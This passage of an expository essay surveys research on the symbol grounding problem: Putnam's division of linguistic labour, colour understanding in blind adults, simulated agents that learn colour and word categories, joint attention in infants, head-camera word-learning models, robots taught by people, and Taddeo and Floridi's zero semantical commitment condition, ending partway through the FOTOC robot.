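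This calculation shows that someone with a modest grounded vocabulary could learn the rest from definitions, despite their circularity, if the definitions were good enough. Real definitions often aren't, because they remind readers what a thing is like but rarely give enough detail to recognise one. The calculation also doesn't show that people learn language this way, and a child who learned 500 words by experience and the rest from definitions would be very unusual. Not all the words that break the circles name things one can see. The small sets draw partly on a central group of words that are common and learned early, but on average less concrete than the words around them. Such words may be difficult to ground by looking or touching, however few there are.

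### Words that speakers cannot apply themselves

Hilary Putnam gave an example of a word that works for a speaker who can't recognise what it refers to. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of both was of a large deciduous tree. But when he said "elm", he referred to elms, and if he pointed to a beech and called it an elm, he was wrong. Since his idea of the two trees was the same, it could not be what made "elm" refer to elms and not beeches.

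Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people want to wear gold, but only a few have to know how to tell whether something is gold. Everyone else can rely on them and still refer to gold when they use the word. Harnad's standard for grounding is the capacity to pick out a symbol's referents, so Putnam's "elm" was ungrounded. But it still referred to elms. If he had ordered an elm from a nursery and received another kind of tree, the nursery would have made a mistake.

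The community in this example still needs perception, because someone has to tell elms from beeches by looking at the leaves or testing a sample. Putnam knew what trees are and could have found an expert. Harnad could accept all this and say that the word is grounded in the expert's head but not in Putnam's. They would then disagree more about whether a word's meaning belongs to an individual or to a community than about Putnam's abilities. For "elm", at least, the community explains more, because only its practice explains why Putnam is wrong when he calls a beech an elm.

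People blind from birth are in a similar position with colour words, except that they cannot learn to apply them by looking. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), tested the view, held by philosophers such as John Locke, that blind people might memorise facts about colours but could never understand them. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Blind participants thus knew that a banana's colour depends on what kind of thing it is, that a stop sign has its colour for a purpose, and that a car's colour is a matter of choice.

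The blind participants knew the facts less well but understood them just as well, which is nearly the reverse of what Locke expected. Kim and colleagues concluded that conversation is better at conveying how colour works than which things have which colour. Their results don't show that language can replace perception, because blind people know bananas, cars and road signs through touch and use, and share much of sighted people's experience of choosing and making things. No description seems able to give them the experience of seeing red, but they can pick out red things with a device that names colours aloud, much as a sighted person uses a test to pick out gold.

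Perception alone is not enough to ground some words. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, gives the example of "holy water", which he thinks people can never ground through perception. Holy water may look, taste and test the same as tap water, but it is holy because a priest has blessed it.

One could try to ground "holy water" by transfer, as "water that a priest has blessed". This works up to a point, since a witness could see the priest, hear the words and keep track of the bottle. But the gestures count as a blessing only because a church recognises them as one, and an actor making the same gestures on a stage would not make the water holy. Words such as "married", "money" and "Tuesday" are similar. People need perception to use them, but even perfect perception would not be enough, because what these words name depends partly on what a community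 accepts and would not exist without that community.

### Colours with and without conversation

If categories and words shape each other, agents that talk should develop more similar categories than agents that don't. Steels and Belpaeme tested this in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), using simulated agents that learned about colour. The agents saw samples from a set of 1,269 standard colour chips, and a model of human colour vision turned each sample into three coordinates in a colour space. An agent represented each colour category by one or more typical points in that space.

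In one version, ten agents played only discrimination games, with four chips in view each time, and never communicated. Within 1,000 games they could distinguish the chips almost every time, but their categories differed from agent to agent. In another version, the agents also played guessing games. They strengthened categories that led to successful conversations, and a hearer with no category for what the speaker had pointed out created one. These agents understood each other in up to 90 percent of games.

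Steels and Belpaeme also simulated agents that inherited their categories and could not change them. In each generation, the half that were best at distinguishing colours survived and produced slightly altered copies of themselves. The table shows how much the agents' categories differed in each version, on a scale where 0 means identical. Steels and Belpaeme ran five separate populations of each type.

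| How agents got their categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learned alone | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| Learned while talking | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |
| Inherited | 0.05–0.40 | 3.67–6.26 |

Agents that learned alone differed from members of their own population almost as much as from agents in other populations. Agents that talked had nearly the same categories as their partners, but not as agents in other populations, so talking led each group to its own way of dividing up the colours. However, agents from two separate talking populations, which had never talked with each other, differed less than agents that had learned alone. Something other than agreement must therefore explain part of the reduction in differences, perhaps a difference in how many categories the agents formed.

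Inheritance made the categories of a group's members just as similar as talking did, so a group can share categories without language. But inheritance adapted much more slowly to new colours. Individual learners adjusted after about two dozen games, while the inheriting population needed about 20 generations, which Steels and Belpaeme equate to at least 400 years for people.

Steels and Belpaeme also asked whether the world could lead agents to similar categories without language. The colour chips were spread fairly evenly, whereas in nature some colours are far more common than others. When agents learned from photographs of plants, animals and landscapes, or of streets and buildings, their categories differed about half as much as with evenly spread colours. Steels and Belpaeme concluded that the body, the environment and language all contribute, and that language takes agents "the final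 stretch" towards shared categories. Their aim was to find a good design for robots, so they did not claim to have settled how people learn colours.

The experiment shows that talking can align categories in agents that adjust their categories after a successful conversation. Steels and Belpaeme built this adjustment into the agents, so the experiment does not show that people do the same. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, replied that the simulations had the right components but combined them wrongly. He argued that colours are untypical of categories in general, and that language evolved because people can use it to teach each other new categories, not to let people looking at the same things tell each other which one they mean. The mushroom thieves fit this account better than the colour agents, since they learn something from a call that they would otherwise have to find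 out for themselves.

Vogt and Smith (2005), in *Learning colour words is slow*, pointed out that children learn colour words slowly, whereas agents in the guessing game learn them quickly. They reported that simulations of cross-situational learning match children's progress better. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objected that the model leaves out much of the variation in how people see colour. All the agents had identical colour vision, which made agreement easier. The experiment might also understate the need for talk, because agents with different colour vision would have had even less in common without it.

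### Words over a fixed way of seeing

A more recent experiment, Vera's *Lexical Consensus* (2026), found almost no effect of talking on categories. Its agents all saw the world through the same vision network, DINOv2, which was already trained on a very large collection of images. The network turned each photograph into a list of 384 numbers and stayed fixed throughout the experiment. The agents learned Lewis Carroll's invented words, such as "slithy", "mimsy" and "vorpal", from a few labelled photographs each. The simplest type of agent represented a word's meaning as the average of the examples it had seen of that word, and named a new photograph by finding the closest average.

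After five examples of each word, an agent correctly named 59 of 60 new photographs of frogs, horses and ships. The vision network already separates frogs from ships, however, so the agent may only have attached names to existing groups. Vera therefore also taught words that each covered two kinds of thing. The network represented some of these pairs similarly and others very differently. The agents saw five examples of each word and chose between three words, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

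| What the word covered | Correct names |
|---|---|
| One kind of thing | 94.3% |
| Two kinds that look alike | 84.7% |
| Two kinds that look moderately different | 65.4% |
| Two kinds that look very different | 53.0% |

The last result, 53 percent, is well above the 33 percent expected by chance, although Vera describes it as approaching that level. Such words were hard for the agents but not impossible. Agents that remembered every example instead of averaging them did no better at naming.

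Similar-looking things are often also related in meaning, so Vera ran a further test with 100 pairs from a larger set of photographs, using a dictionary-like database of English to measure how closely related two words are. Vera wrote down in advance which results would count for and against the idea that appearance matters more than meaning. Agents correctly named about 88 percent of photographs when the two kinds looked alike and about 82 percent when they did not, whether or not the kinds were related in meaning. The difference is modest, but it fits Harnad's view that perception determines which categories are easy to name.

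Vera ran several controls to check that the agents depended on what they saw. When Vera replaced the network's output with random numbers, accuracy fell to 30 percent, about the same as guessing. When Vera scrambled the labels 100 times, accuracy averaged 34 percent. The agents also distinguished photographs of unfamiliar things from photographs of familiar ones fairly reliably, though a strict cut-off made them reject 30 percent of the familiar ones.

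Vera then had several agents learn the same words from different photographs. In each round they all named the same new photographs, and a name became the group's choice if at least 70 percent of the agents used it. Agents that received this choice as feedback all agreed on 97.8 percent of photographs after six rounds, and the group's choices were always right. Without feedback, they all agreed on 93.3 percent, and the group's choices were right 98.3 percent of the time, so there was very little for feedback to improve.

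It also barely changed the agents' categories. The average distance between two agents' versions of a word shrank by about 0.0015, on a scale where unrelated kinds of photograph were about 0.9 apart. Vera next gave each agent an adjustable layer between the vision network and its words, so that feedback could reshape its categories. Agents that received the group's choices ended up 0.058 apart, further than the 0.039 for agents that received random feedback. Vera concluded that agents can share words without language having changed how they perceive.

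This does not contradict Steels and Belpaeme, because the more the world and the senses determine a category, the less agents have to settle through conversation. The colour agents began with no categories and saw evenly spread colours that they could divide in many ways, while Vera's agents began with a vision network that already grouped the photographs much as people do. The finding that natural photographs halved the differences between colour agents also fits this explanation.

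Vera's agents depended on society even without feedback, because the experimenter chose the words, decided what each one covered and gave every agent correctly labelled examples, as a community does for a child. Their agreement shows that learners who perceive things the same way and have the same teacher will use words alike without discussing them.

Vera recognises that the test of feedback was too easy and suggests repeating it with words for things that look moderately different, where single agents were right only about 65 percent of the time. Letting the vision network change would also help, since agents with fixed perception cannot show whether talking affects how they see.

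## What do children, and robots taught like children, show?

Vera's agents learned from photographs that came with the right names, but nobody labels a child's surroundings this way. A parent says "want a bit more on your spoon?" while the child looks at the spoon, the bowl or something across the room, and the child has to work out which word goes with what. Yet infants begin to connect words with things between six and nine months. By 18 to 24 months they understand about 300 words on average, mostly nouns, according to figures cited in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Researchers disagree about how much of this learning comes from other people's help and how much from hearing words and seeing things at the same time.

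### Attending to the same thing

A young infant attends either to a toy or to a person. From about nine months, it can attend to a toy together with a person, which is the beginning of joint attention. The psychologists Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello described in 1998 how this ability develops between 9 and 15 months. Kwisthout and colleagues summarise this work as distinguishing three skills that appear in a fixed order.

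Infants start checking attention at 9 to 10 months. An infant playing with a toy looks up at the adult's face and then back at the toy, which suggests that it knows the adult is attending to the toy too. At about 10.5 months, infants start following attention. They look where an adult is looking or pointing and notice something they had not been attending to. Directing attention comes last, at about 12.6 months, when infants try to get an adult to look at something. Later studies found the same order in other children, including autistic children.

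Infants speak their first words at around twelve months, about the time these skills appear. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because infants also learn to combine reaching and grasping smoothly at about thirteen months. Differences between children are more informative. Kwisthout and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Mundy and colleagues, which found that how often children used the three skills between 9 and 18 months predicted their results on language tests at 24 months. Autistic children often have difficulty with language, and their ability to engage in joint attention predicts how much difficulty they have. But a child who is developing quickly in general might be ahead in both joint attention and language, so these studies do not show that joint attention caused the difference in language.

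The adult's behavior also seems to matter. Oudeyer, Kachergis and Schueller (2019), in *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development*, review research in which caregivers who talked about objects their infants were already focusing on had children with larger vocabularies than caregivers who tried to redirect their infants' attention. This could mean that a word is easier to learn when the child is already looking at the object it names. But a parent might also redirect a child more often because the child responds less.

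For joint attention, an infant only needs to notice what someone is attending to, and perhaps that they want something. This does not require a full understanding of other minds. Children usually cannot pass tests of whether they understand other people's false beliefs until they are about four, and by then they already know many words.

### Before the first words

Stephen Cowley thinks that caregivers draw infants into meaning long before nine months. His "external" view of grounding gives other people a part in forming a child's categories. *Grounding signs of culture* analyses an African example in which a 14-week-old baby already uses culturally specific signs of what a caregiver wants. Infants can't pick out words from continuous speech until they are five to seven months old, so the baby is presumably responding to things like the mother's voice, face and timing. On Cowley's account,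 the baby's inborn tendencies and the mother's way of doing things in her culture together give their shared activity a particular sense.

In a later paper on symbol grounding, Cowley argues that learning to talk comes from an infant's growing independence rather than from learning to categorise speech sounds. Babies' small, quick reactions become coordinated with an adult's slower, more deliberate actions. Because babies connect feelings with what tends to happen next, baby and caregiver develop routines that follow social norms. By the time the baby is nine months old, its caregiver may be prompting it to fetch things, and when it does, she may conclude that it understands her words.

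The baby may be able to fetch the right thing without understanding any words, by relying on the caregiver's gaze, her outstretched hand and the familiar routine. Even if the caregiver is wrong to conclude that the baby understood her, her conclusion could help, because she will keep talking to the baby as someone who understands and will expect answers. This reverses the order in Harnad's account, where a child first learns to recognise horses and then attaches a name to them. For Cowley, children take part in exchanges that involve words before the words mean anything to them.

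Cowley closely analyzes particular exchanges. This can show that a baby's responses to a caregiver depend on their culture, but it can't easily show that these early routines are necessary for learning words later. A dog can also learn to fetch things from a tone of voice and a gesture, and it does not go on to talk. Cowley would need more than the routines to explain the difference. He does appeal to human predispositions, but these could include an ability to form categories much as Harnad described.

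### Three ways to rule out a meaning

Kwisthout and colleagues wanted to know why joint attention would help with words, and why its three skills develop in this order. Their answer is that each skill reduces the number of meanings a learner has to consider. They explain it with a child and mother who are playing with four toy dogs, when the child does not know the word "furry":

| Dog | Colour | Pattern | Material |
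|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Striped | Furry |
| Second | Green | Striped | Furry |
| Third | Red | Dotted | Plastic |
| Fourth | Yellow | Striped | Plastic |

If a mother just says "furry", the word could stand for any of seven properties. Suppose instead that her child is playing with the first dog and the mother, who is looking at it too, says "That is furry, isn't it?" By checking what she is attending to, the child can narrow the meaning to red, striped or furry. The mother then points out the second dog as "another furry thing", and the child follows her attention and rules out red. Guessing that the word means "striped", the child draws the mother's attention to the fourth dog and asks "furry?" The mother says no, which leaves only furry.

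In the simulation, ten agents that started with no words talked about 64 objects. Each object had three properties with four possible values each, so there were twelve features to name. In each game, a speaker and a hearer saw four objects, and the speaker named one feature of one of them. The hearer relied on cross-situational learning. Kwisthout and colleagues tested every combination of the three skills, including none, and ran each version 100 times.

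Without joint attention, a hearer had to consider 8.3 features per game on average, and even after 100,000 games agents understood each other only about a quarter of the time. When agents could follow and direct attention but not check it, they understood each other 73 percent of the time. Agents that could check attention usually reached perfect understanding, but how long they took depended on which other skills they had.

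| Skills | Average number of games before perfect understanding |
|---|---|
| Checking only | 66,147 |
| Checking and directing | 18,546 |
| Checking and following | 2,403 |
| All three | 2,223 |

Checking attention helped most on its own, followed by following attention and then directing it. Infants acquire the three skills in the same order. Kwisthout and colleagues suggest that the most useful skills may have evolved first, which may be why infants also develop them first. They acknowledge that other factors, such as how hard each skill is, could also explain the order.

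The ranking also depends on how they programmed the skills. An adult directing a child's attention usually points at the thing they are talking about. In the simulation, the speaker instead drew the hearer's attention to a different object with the same feature, because pointing at the original object would have had the same effect on learning as checking attention. If no other object had the feature, the hearer gained nothing. Following attention came second partly because of this choice. The simulation supports the claim that joint attention speeds up word learning in agents that learn by counting, but it is weak evidence about the order of infant development.

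### Infants in Mozambique and the Netherlands

In most simulations of this kind, the programmer decides how often joint attention occurs, which may not match how often children experience it. Paul Vogt and J. Douglas Mastin therefore set out to measure what happens in children's homes. *Anchoring social symbol grounding in children's interactions* (2013) describes the project and its first results.

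They give a version of Quine's rabbit from rural Mozambique. A visitor who doesn't speak Changana arrives at a family's home, and someone brings a chair and says "utshama". This could be a greeting or a remark about the weather. When the person puts the chair down, gestures towards it and repeats the word, the visitor can tell it has something to do with the chair. But "utshama" is a form of the verb "to sit", not the word for "chair", and the visitor would need to hear it in several more situations to find this out. Joint attention to an object narrows down the meaning of a word, but it can also suggest the wrong one.

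Vogt and Mastin filmed 14 infants in an urban community in Mozambique, 14 in a rural community there and 12 in a community in the Netherlands. They filmed the infants at home during everyday activities, at average ages of 13, 17 and 25 months. They chose to study natural behaviour because experiments show what children can do, which may differ from what they usually do. At each age they also estimated the infants' vocabularies with a standard questionnaire, which they adapted to the local languages.

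They analysed about 30 minutes of each video, recording what the infant was attending to, whom it was with, and the speech and gestures it produced or received. They had to extend an existing set of categories, because psychologists had developed it by watching staged play. One addition separated two kinds of joint attention. In "coordinated" joint attention, infant and partner share a goal concerning an object, for example when one hands a toy to the other. In "shared" joint attention, both know they are attending to the same thing but have no obvious common goal, for example when someone walks past and they both look.

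The results from urban Mozambique fit the predictions of earlier simulations, but those from the rural community did not. Rural infants who spent more time in coordinated joint attention at 13 months tended to have smaller vocabularies later. The amount of speech and accompanying gestures that people addressed to rural infants at that age did not predict their later vocabularies, although it did in Western studies.

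Vogt and Mastin had no explanation, but suggested looking at the role of siblings. In the rural community, siblings interacted with the infants more and more over time, eventually more than the mothers did. A measure taken at 13 months may therefore be a poor guide to who was talking to the child a year later. Another possibility is that coordinated joint attention serves different purposes in different places. If caregivers and infants in one community often pass objects to each other without naming them, such episodes would help little with vocabulary and take up time the infants could spend listening to others.

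These are correlations among 14 infants, so a few unusual children could have affected them considerably. They suggest that how often an infant engages in joint attention is not a reliable measure of how much help the infant gets with learning words, at least outside the kind of families that psychologists have mostly studied. In the guessing game, each exchange of attention is about a word, but in a household with several generations present, much of the talk around an infant is addressed to other people, and an exchange over an object may involve no relevant words. The correlations don't show that joint attention makes words harder to learn, and it would be surprising if it did.

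### One child's view

If children don't depend on frequent pointing and naming, they might learn a good deal just from which words and sights occur together. In 2024, Vong and colleagues tested how much could be learned this way, using recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child sometimes wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They took 600,000 still images and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video with speech, about one percent of the child's waking hours.

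Their model had two neural networks, one for images and one for utterances, and each turned its input into a list of numbers. Training moved the lists for an image and an utterance closer together if the two had occurred at the same time in the recordings, and further apart if they had not. The researchers built in no rules about what words tend to mean, no ability to follow a gaze, and no list of things a word might refer to.

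Vong and colleagues tested the model with a method that psychologists use with children. They gave it a word such as "ball" and four images, and it had to choose the image that matched. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. One test used 22 kinds of thing in frames from the child's recordings. The other used 64 in photographs the model had never seen, each showing one object on a white background. The table compares the model with four alternatives.

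| Model | Frames from the child's recordings | New objects on white backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, but with images and utterances paired at random | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, but with a vision network that had learned nothing | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Trained on frames that people had labelled | 81.6% | 90.7% |

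The model failed when its images and utterances no longer matched, so it had learned from the way they occurred together. On the child's own surroundings, it did almost as well as CLIP, which had seen several orders of magnitude more examples. It did much worse on the new objects, but still scored above chance on 58 of the 64 kinds. In the recordings, the child's family had talked about some of these objects often and others rarely, with 481 mentions of a ball but only three each of a kayak, a pizza and a tricycle.

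The model's mistakes show what learning by association alone can miss. It did badly on "hand" because the adults had mostly said the word while the child was playing with sand, so the model associated it with sand. A child would have further evidence, such as an adult touching the child's hand while saying the word. To estimate how much clearer teaching helps, Vong and colleagues also trained a model on one percent of the labelled frames. It did slightly better than the model that learned from natural speech, and they concluded that one direct label was worth at least seven examples from ordinary talk.

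These results count against the view that children could not begin learning words without special built-in constraints. Despite Quine's indeterminacy, a fairly general learning method can find many of the right connections. But the recordings already contain the effects of shared attention, so the model does not show that shared attention is unnecessary. The head-mounted camera recorded what the child had turned towards, and the adults were often talking about what the child was doing. Oudeyer and colleagues report that when infants play with toys, one object often fills most of their view, usually because they or a caregiver are holding it, and that caregivers are likely to mention that object. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement helped the model indirectly.

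A stricter test would use recordings from a household where people rarely talk to an infant about what it is looking at, perhaps one like those in rural Mozambique. If the same model learned almost as many words from these recordings, it would seem more likely that association is enough to explain early vocabulary. If it learned few words while the children there learned many, the children would have to be using something the model lacks.

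The model also learned differently from a child. Its words were written and separated by spaces, whereas infants first have to find words in a stream of sound, and it went through the same recordings repeatedly. But it had only a small fraction of the child's experience, and it could not touch anything or ask questions. It was also given still images, which probably made verbs harder to learn. So the experiment shows what can be learned from a child's surroundings, but not how the child learned it.

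Some estimates suggest that association could also produce a large vocabulary. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a simulated learner that ruled out every meaning that was not present when it heard a word. It could acquire 60,000 words, about as many as an adult knows, by hearing 142 words a day for 18 years. But the simulation assumed that people only say a word when its meaning is present, and parents often talk about things that aren't there. It also assumed that every meaning was equally common. When some meanings are much more common than others, as in real life, simulations predict that learning takes orders of magnitude longer.

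### Robots with human teachers

Researchers can vary how a robot's teacher behaves more freely than they can with a child's parents. In *AIBO's first words* (2000), Frédéric Kaplan and Luc Steels taught words to AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. According to Oudeyer and colleagues, the study compared three kinds of teaching. In the first, a person watched where the robot was looking and timed pointing gestures so that it attended to the right thing when it heard the word. In the second, the person spoke to the robot but used no gestures to guide its attention. In the third, the person described the scene regardless of what the robot was looking at.

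The difference lies in the quality of the examples the robot receives. If the teacher says "ball" while AIBO's camera is facing a wall, the robot counts this as evidence that "ball" means something about the wall. The more often this happens, the more correct examples it needs to compensate. An engaged teacher avoids most such errors. The comparison lets researchers measure how much a learner gains from each level of engagement. They cannot easily do this with children, because no one could ask parents to spend months ignoring what their child is looking at.

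The AIBO experiment may overestimate how much children need an attentive teacher. The robot did not look for what its teacher had in mind, so the teacher had to establish joint attention almost alone. A one-year-old who hears an unfamiliar word can follow the speaker's gaze, and so may learn from a teacher who makes no special effort.

The European ITALK project mainly used a more childlike robot, iCub, a humanoid the size of a toddler. The project aimed to find out how learning to act, learning from others and learning language support each other during the first two years of life. In *The ITALK Project*, Broz, Nehaniv and colleagues (2014) arrange the experiments by the age at which infants reach each stage of development.

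Babbling is one of the earliest stages of learning to speak. In *Interactive Language Learning by Robots*, Lyon, Nehaniv and Saunders (2012) had the robot iCub produce random syllables in conversation with participants and adjust them to the speech it heard. When the robot happened to say a word, people responded positively, which made it more likely to repeat the word. It learned several one-syllable words this way, but only their forms, since nothing connected them to any thing or category. This shows that a learner could acquire some words, with other people's help, before grounding them.

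Another ITALK system learned word meanings from a human tutor by associating words with features of the robot's surroundings or body. It relied on people's tendency to emphasise important words when they talk to small children. The tutors spoke more like this over successive sessions, as they realised how little the robot could do. The researchers later used the system to study how a robot could learn to say "no". Toddlers often use this word early to refuse things, and a parent cannot point to any object as its referent.

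At the end of the project, the researchers combined several of these systems in one demonstration. iCub first learned names for objects from a tutor, then words for actions and properties from the tutor's descriptions of what the robot was doing, and finally simple grammar from the speech it had heard. The demonstration shows that each stage can provide what the next one needs. Because the researchers planned the sequence, which resembles a child's, it does not explain why children go through the stages in this order.

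The project's best evidence about children may come from studying the people who taught its robots. Broz and colleagues report that people adapt to what they think a robot can do rather than simply talking to it as they would to a child, and that childlike behaviour influences them far more than a childlike appearance. When a simulated robot just looked at whatever stood out most, people did not start teaching it. Making the robot look and reach in response to what the person did influenced how people taught it, especially in the first moments. Parents also follow the attention of younger infants more closely than that of older ones. So infants probably affect how much teaching they receive by the way they look at people and things, long before they can speak. This fits Cowley's claim that infants take an active part in their exchanges with caregivers.

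A robot can also learn from a person for much longer than a laboratory session. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues, 2018) reports that a robot learned about 70 words from a user in a month. This may be the robot that Nishihara, Aoki and colleagues describe in *階層ディリクレ過程を用いたロボットによる概念と言語の長期学習* (roughly, "long-term learning of concepts and language by a robot"). That robot also learned from one person for a month. The study extended Nakamura's method of forming categories from several senses so that the robot learned word meanings and speech recognition at the same time. The researchers found that learning both together improved both, because knowing what kind of object was present helped the robot recognise the word, and the word helped it categorise the object.

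This resembles Steels's argument that agents should learn categories and words together. It also suggests why an infant might learn words before it can hear them clearly. But the robot had one patient teacher whose job was to show it objects and name them, while the children in the rural community Vogt and Mastin studied had several caregivers who also had other things to do.

### Modelling a particular child

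Researchers can observe what children experience and how quickly their vocabularies grow, but they can't switch off a child's ability to follow a gaze to find out how much it matters. They can do this with a simulated learner, though it may learn differently from a child. Vogt and Mastin planned to combine observation and simulation in a model called SCAFFOLD.

Vogt and Mastin planned for each simulation to represent the home of one infant they had filmed. The recordings would determine how many adults, siblings and other children were present, how often each interacted with the infant, and which gestures they used. Older agents would speak the recorded utterances. The infant agent would start without words. Social cues and general assumptions about words would narrow the possible meanings, and the agent would then learn by counting how often each word occurred with each remaining meaning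 across situations. One of these assumptions is that a thing has only one name. Because languages contain synonyms, Vogt and Mastin thought the agent should treat this only as a tendency.

The plan also required measurements that earlier simulations had not used. In the guessing game, pointing always identifies the right object. In real life, a person pointing across a yard could mean any of several things, while someone holding up a cup leaves little doubt. Vogt and Mastin were running experiments to measure how accurately people interpret pointing and gaze from different distances.

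The model would be tested by comparing the growth of the simulated infant's vocabulary with that of the real one. Vogt and Mastin argued that earlier models had seldom been tested this way, because researchers compared them with each other and not with the children whose experience they represented. A model with so many adjustable parts might still fit 40 infants for the wrong reasons. Vogt and Mastin therefore wanted to apply a model that explained one community to the others, and expected to need years of revision and data from more cultures. Even if the model succeeded in all three communities, they would consider this "convincing, but not conclusive, evidence" that children learn in the same way.

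## Has the symbol grounding problem been solved?

Children and robots with human teachers learn words that a community already has, but the robots in Steels's language games invented their own. In 2008 Steels argued that these experiments had solved the symbol grounding problem. Whether they did depends on whether a solution has to explain how a machine can use words to pick out things, how it can connect words with things by itself, or how it can understand words as a person does. Steels claimed to have explained the first two, but he did not claim that his robots feel anything.

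### From Shakey to the language game

Steels calls a symbol grounded if an agent has an effective method, such as a pattern-recognition program, for deciding which objects the symbol's concept fits. By this definition, robots already had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. Shakey, a mobile robot from the research institute SRI, had a computer that Steels says was about as powerful as the processor in a modern hotel doorknob, but it could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. It built a model of its surroundings, interpreted the command in terms of that model, and then made and followed a plan.

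However, he accepted one part of Searle's criticism. Nils Nilsson and Shakey's other designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and written the programs that linked these words to what the robot perceived, so Shakey's meanings came from its designers. Steels therefore thought that the Chinese room argument makes sense only as a claim that brains can generate their own meanings and computers cannot. Refuting that claim would require a robot that establishes the links between its symbols and the world by itself. Harnad used the word "intrinsic" in 1990, which Steels, like Cangelosi, takes to mean "autonomous".

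By the late 1970s, AI researchers had found that recognition programs had to be too complicated and situation-specific to write by hand. They turned to supervised learning, in which people show a program examples and counterexamples of a word's proper use. Steels thought Deb Roy's robot, which learned words from example sentences and scenes, was probably the most impressive recent case. But people still chose the examples, arranged the robot's surroundings, and supplied the words and a human language's way of dividing up the world. Steels believed this approach would never solve the symbol grounding problem, however well the robots learned.

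Steels's own experiments had no teacher. He required a body that acts without remote control, a task that makes some distinctions relevant, a method of forming categories, and a way for agents to invent words and adjust them to one another. In the version he describes, humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall walk up to a table and play the colour game with the samples there, without knowing in advance which colours they will see. If the experimenters put out only shades of blue, the robots develop finer distinctions among blues.

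Steels used success in the game as an objective test. Robots that failed to coordinate their words and categories would succeed only by chance, but these robots came to succeed almost every time. Since nobody had programmed or taught them the words or the categories, he concluded that the meanings were the robots' own.

The success rate supports only part of this conclusion. A high rate shows that the robots can communicate with their words, but the claim that the meanings are their own depends on how little the designers supplied. Shakey also succeeded at its task, and Steels did not count that as a solution to the symbol grounding problem.

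Steels also set a harder standard in the same chapter. He discusses a four-year-old's drawing of a double-decker bus, with the conductor in the middle and windows that get bigger towards the front, where children like to sit. In his view, the problem is solved only if we understand, at least in principle, how individuals choose the meanings they find worth expressing, how they take different perspectives, and how they combine meanings. He and Martin Loetzsch made progress on perspective with robots that developed words for spatial relations and ways to mark whose point of view they were using. But the colour robots name whatever sets a sample apart because the game requires it, which doesn't explain how an agent could find one thing more worth mentioning than another, as the child did with the conductor.

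### The zero semantical commitment condition

In 2005 Taddeo and Floridi proposed a stricter standard, the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, a solution may not rely on meanings built into the agent from the start or supplied by someone who already understands language. The agent may have sensors, computing power and learning procedures, as long as these do not already contain meanings. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them failed.

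Taddeo and Floridi agreed with Steels about teachers. One of the eight proposals involved Kismet, a robot head at MIT that learned the word "green" when a trainer said it and showed it a green object. They thought this hardly differed from loading a table of words and objects into the robot. They also argued that Kismet would use "green" as a proper name for that one object, because it had no category of green things.

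They had two objections to Vogt's guessing game. First, Vogt defined a symbol as a relation between form, meaning and referent. They argued that a string of signs can have a meaning only for an agent that can already interpret it, so the definition assumes what Vogt needed to explain. Second, they argued that the game only helps agents share symbols they have already grounded, and compared it to giving the Chinese dictionary to several learners instead of one.

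The dictionary comparison does not fit Vogt's robots. A learner with only a dictionary sees nothing but Chinese characters, whereas the robots had light sensors and formed categories from their readings. The objection to his definition is stronger, because an agent could tell two lights apart without the difference meaning anything to it. Vogt replied that he would assume robots that construct symbols do so meaningfully. As Taddeo and Floridi say, this assumption may be useful for building robots, but it cannot show that the problem is solved.

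Taddeo and Floridi's review does not cover Steels's chapter, which came three years later, but the condition applies to his robots too. It permits their cameras and their procedure for creating categories, but it may not permit the script of the game. When the hearer points at a sample, the speaker takes the gesture to indicate that sample because the programmers gave it that meaning. The robots then use this sign to settle the meanings of all the others. The script also defines success. Taddeo and Floridi rejected CLARION, a learning system by Ron Sun, because its programmer had set the tasks, goals, rewards and punishments, and they would have to reject the colour robots on the same grounds.

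A defender of Steels could answer that the designers supplied only a procedure, which the condition allows. The rules do not specify what the word "wabado" will mean or how many kinds of blue a robot will need. This is a good answer for the words, but not for the pointing or the goal.

However, people would fail the condition too if it excluded built-in goals, since babies are born with hunger and an interest in faces. Taddeo and Floridi reply that we may assume a natural predisposition for language in people but not in a machine, because the question is how a machine could begin to have meanings. That is a reasonable rule against circular explanations, but if no known speaker started from nothing, a machine's failure to do so is not evidence that its words lack meaning.

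Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no solution can meet the zero semantic commitment condition. An agent without goals cannot succeed or fail, so it cannot use a symbol rightly or wrongly, and a symbol that nobody can use wrongly has no meaning. If the condition rules out both innate goals and goals supplied from outside, then no agent that meets it can have meaningful symbols.

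### A robot that names its own movements

In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2007) tried to satisfy their own condition by starting from action. Their example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory with a light sensor on each side. Whenever it turns left, it enters a particular internal state, which is the first meaning. They argue that nobody has to supply a meaning, because FOTOC can be in this state without interpreting anything, and it does not matter why it turned.

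FOTOC consists of two machines, which produce a symbol as follows.

1. The first machine interacts with the surroundings. Each interaction *e* puts it into a state S = f(*e*).
2. The second machine reads this state, but less precisely. It may register a turn of 32 degrees simply as a left turn.
3. The second machine takes an unused symbol from its stock and stores it together with the state. The symbol is therefore g(S), or g(f(*e*)).
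4. When it later receives a state that it cannot tell apart from a stored one, it produces the stored symbol again.

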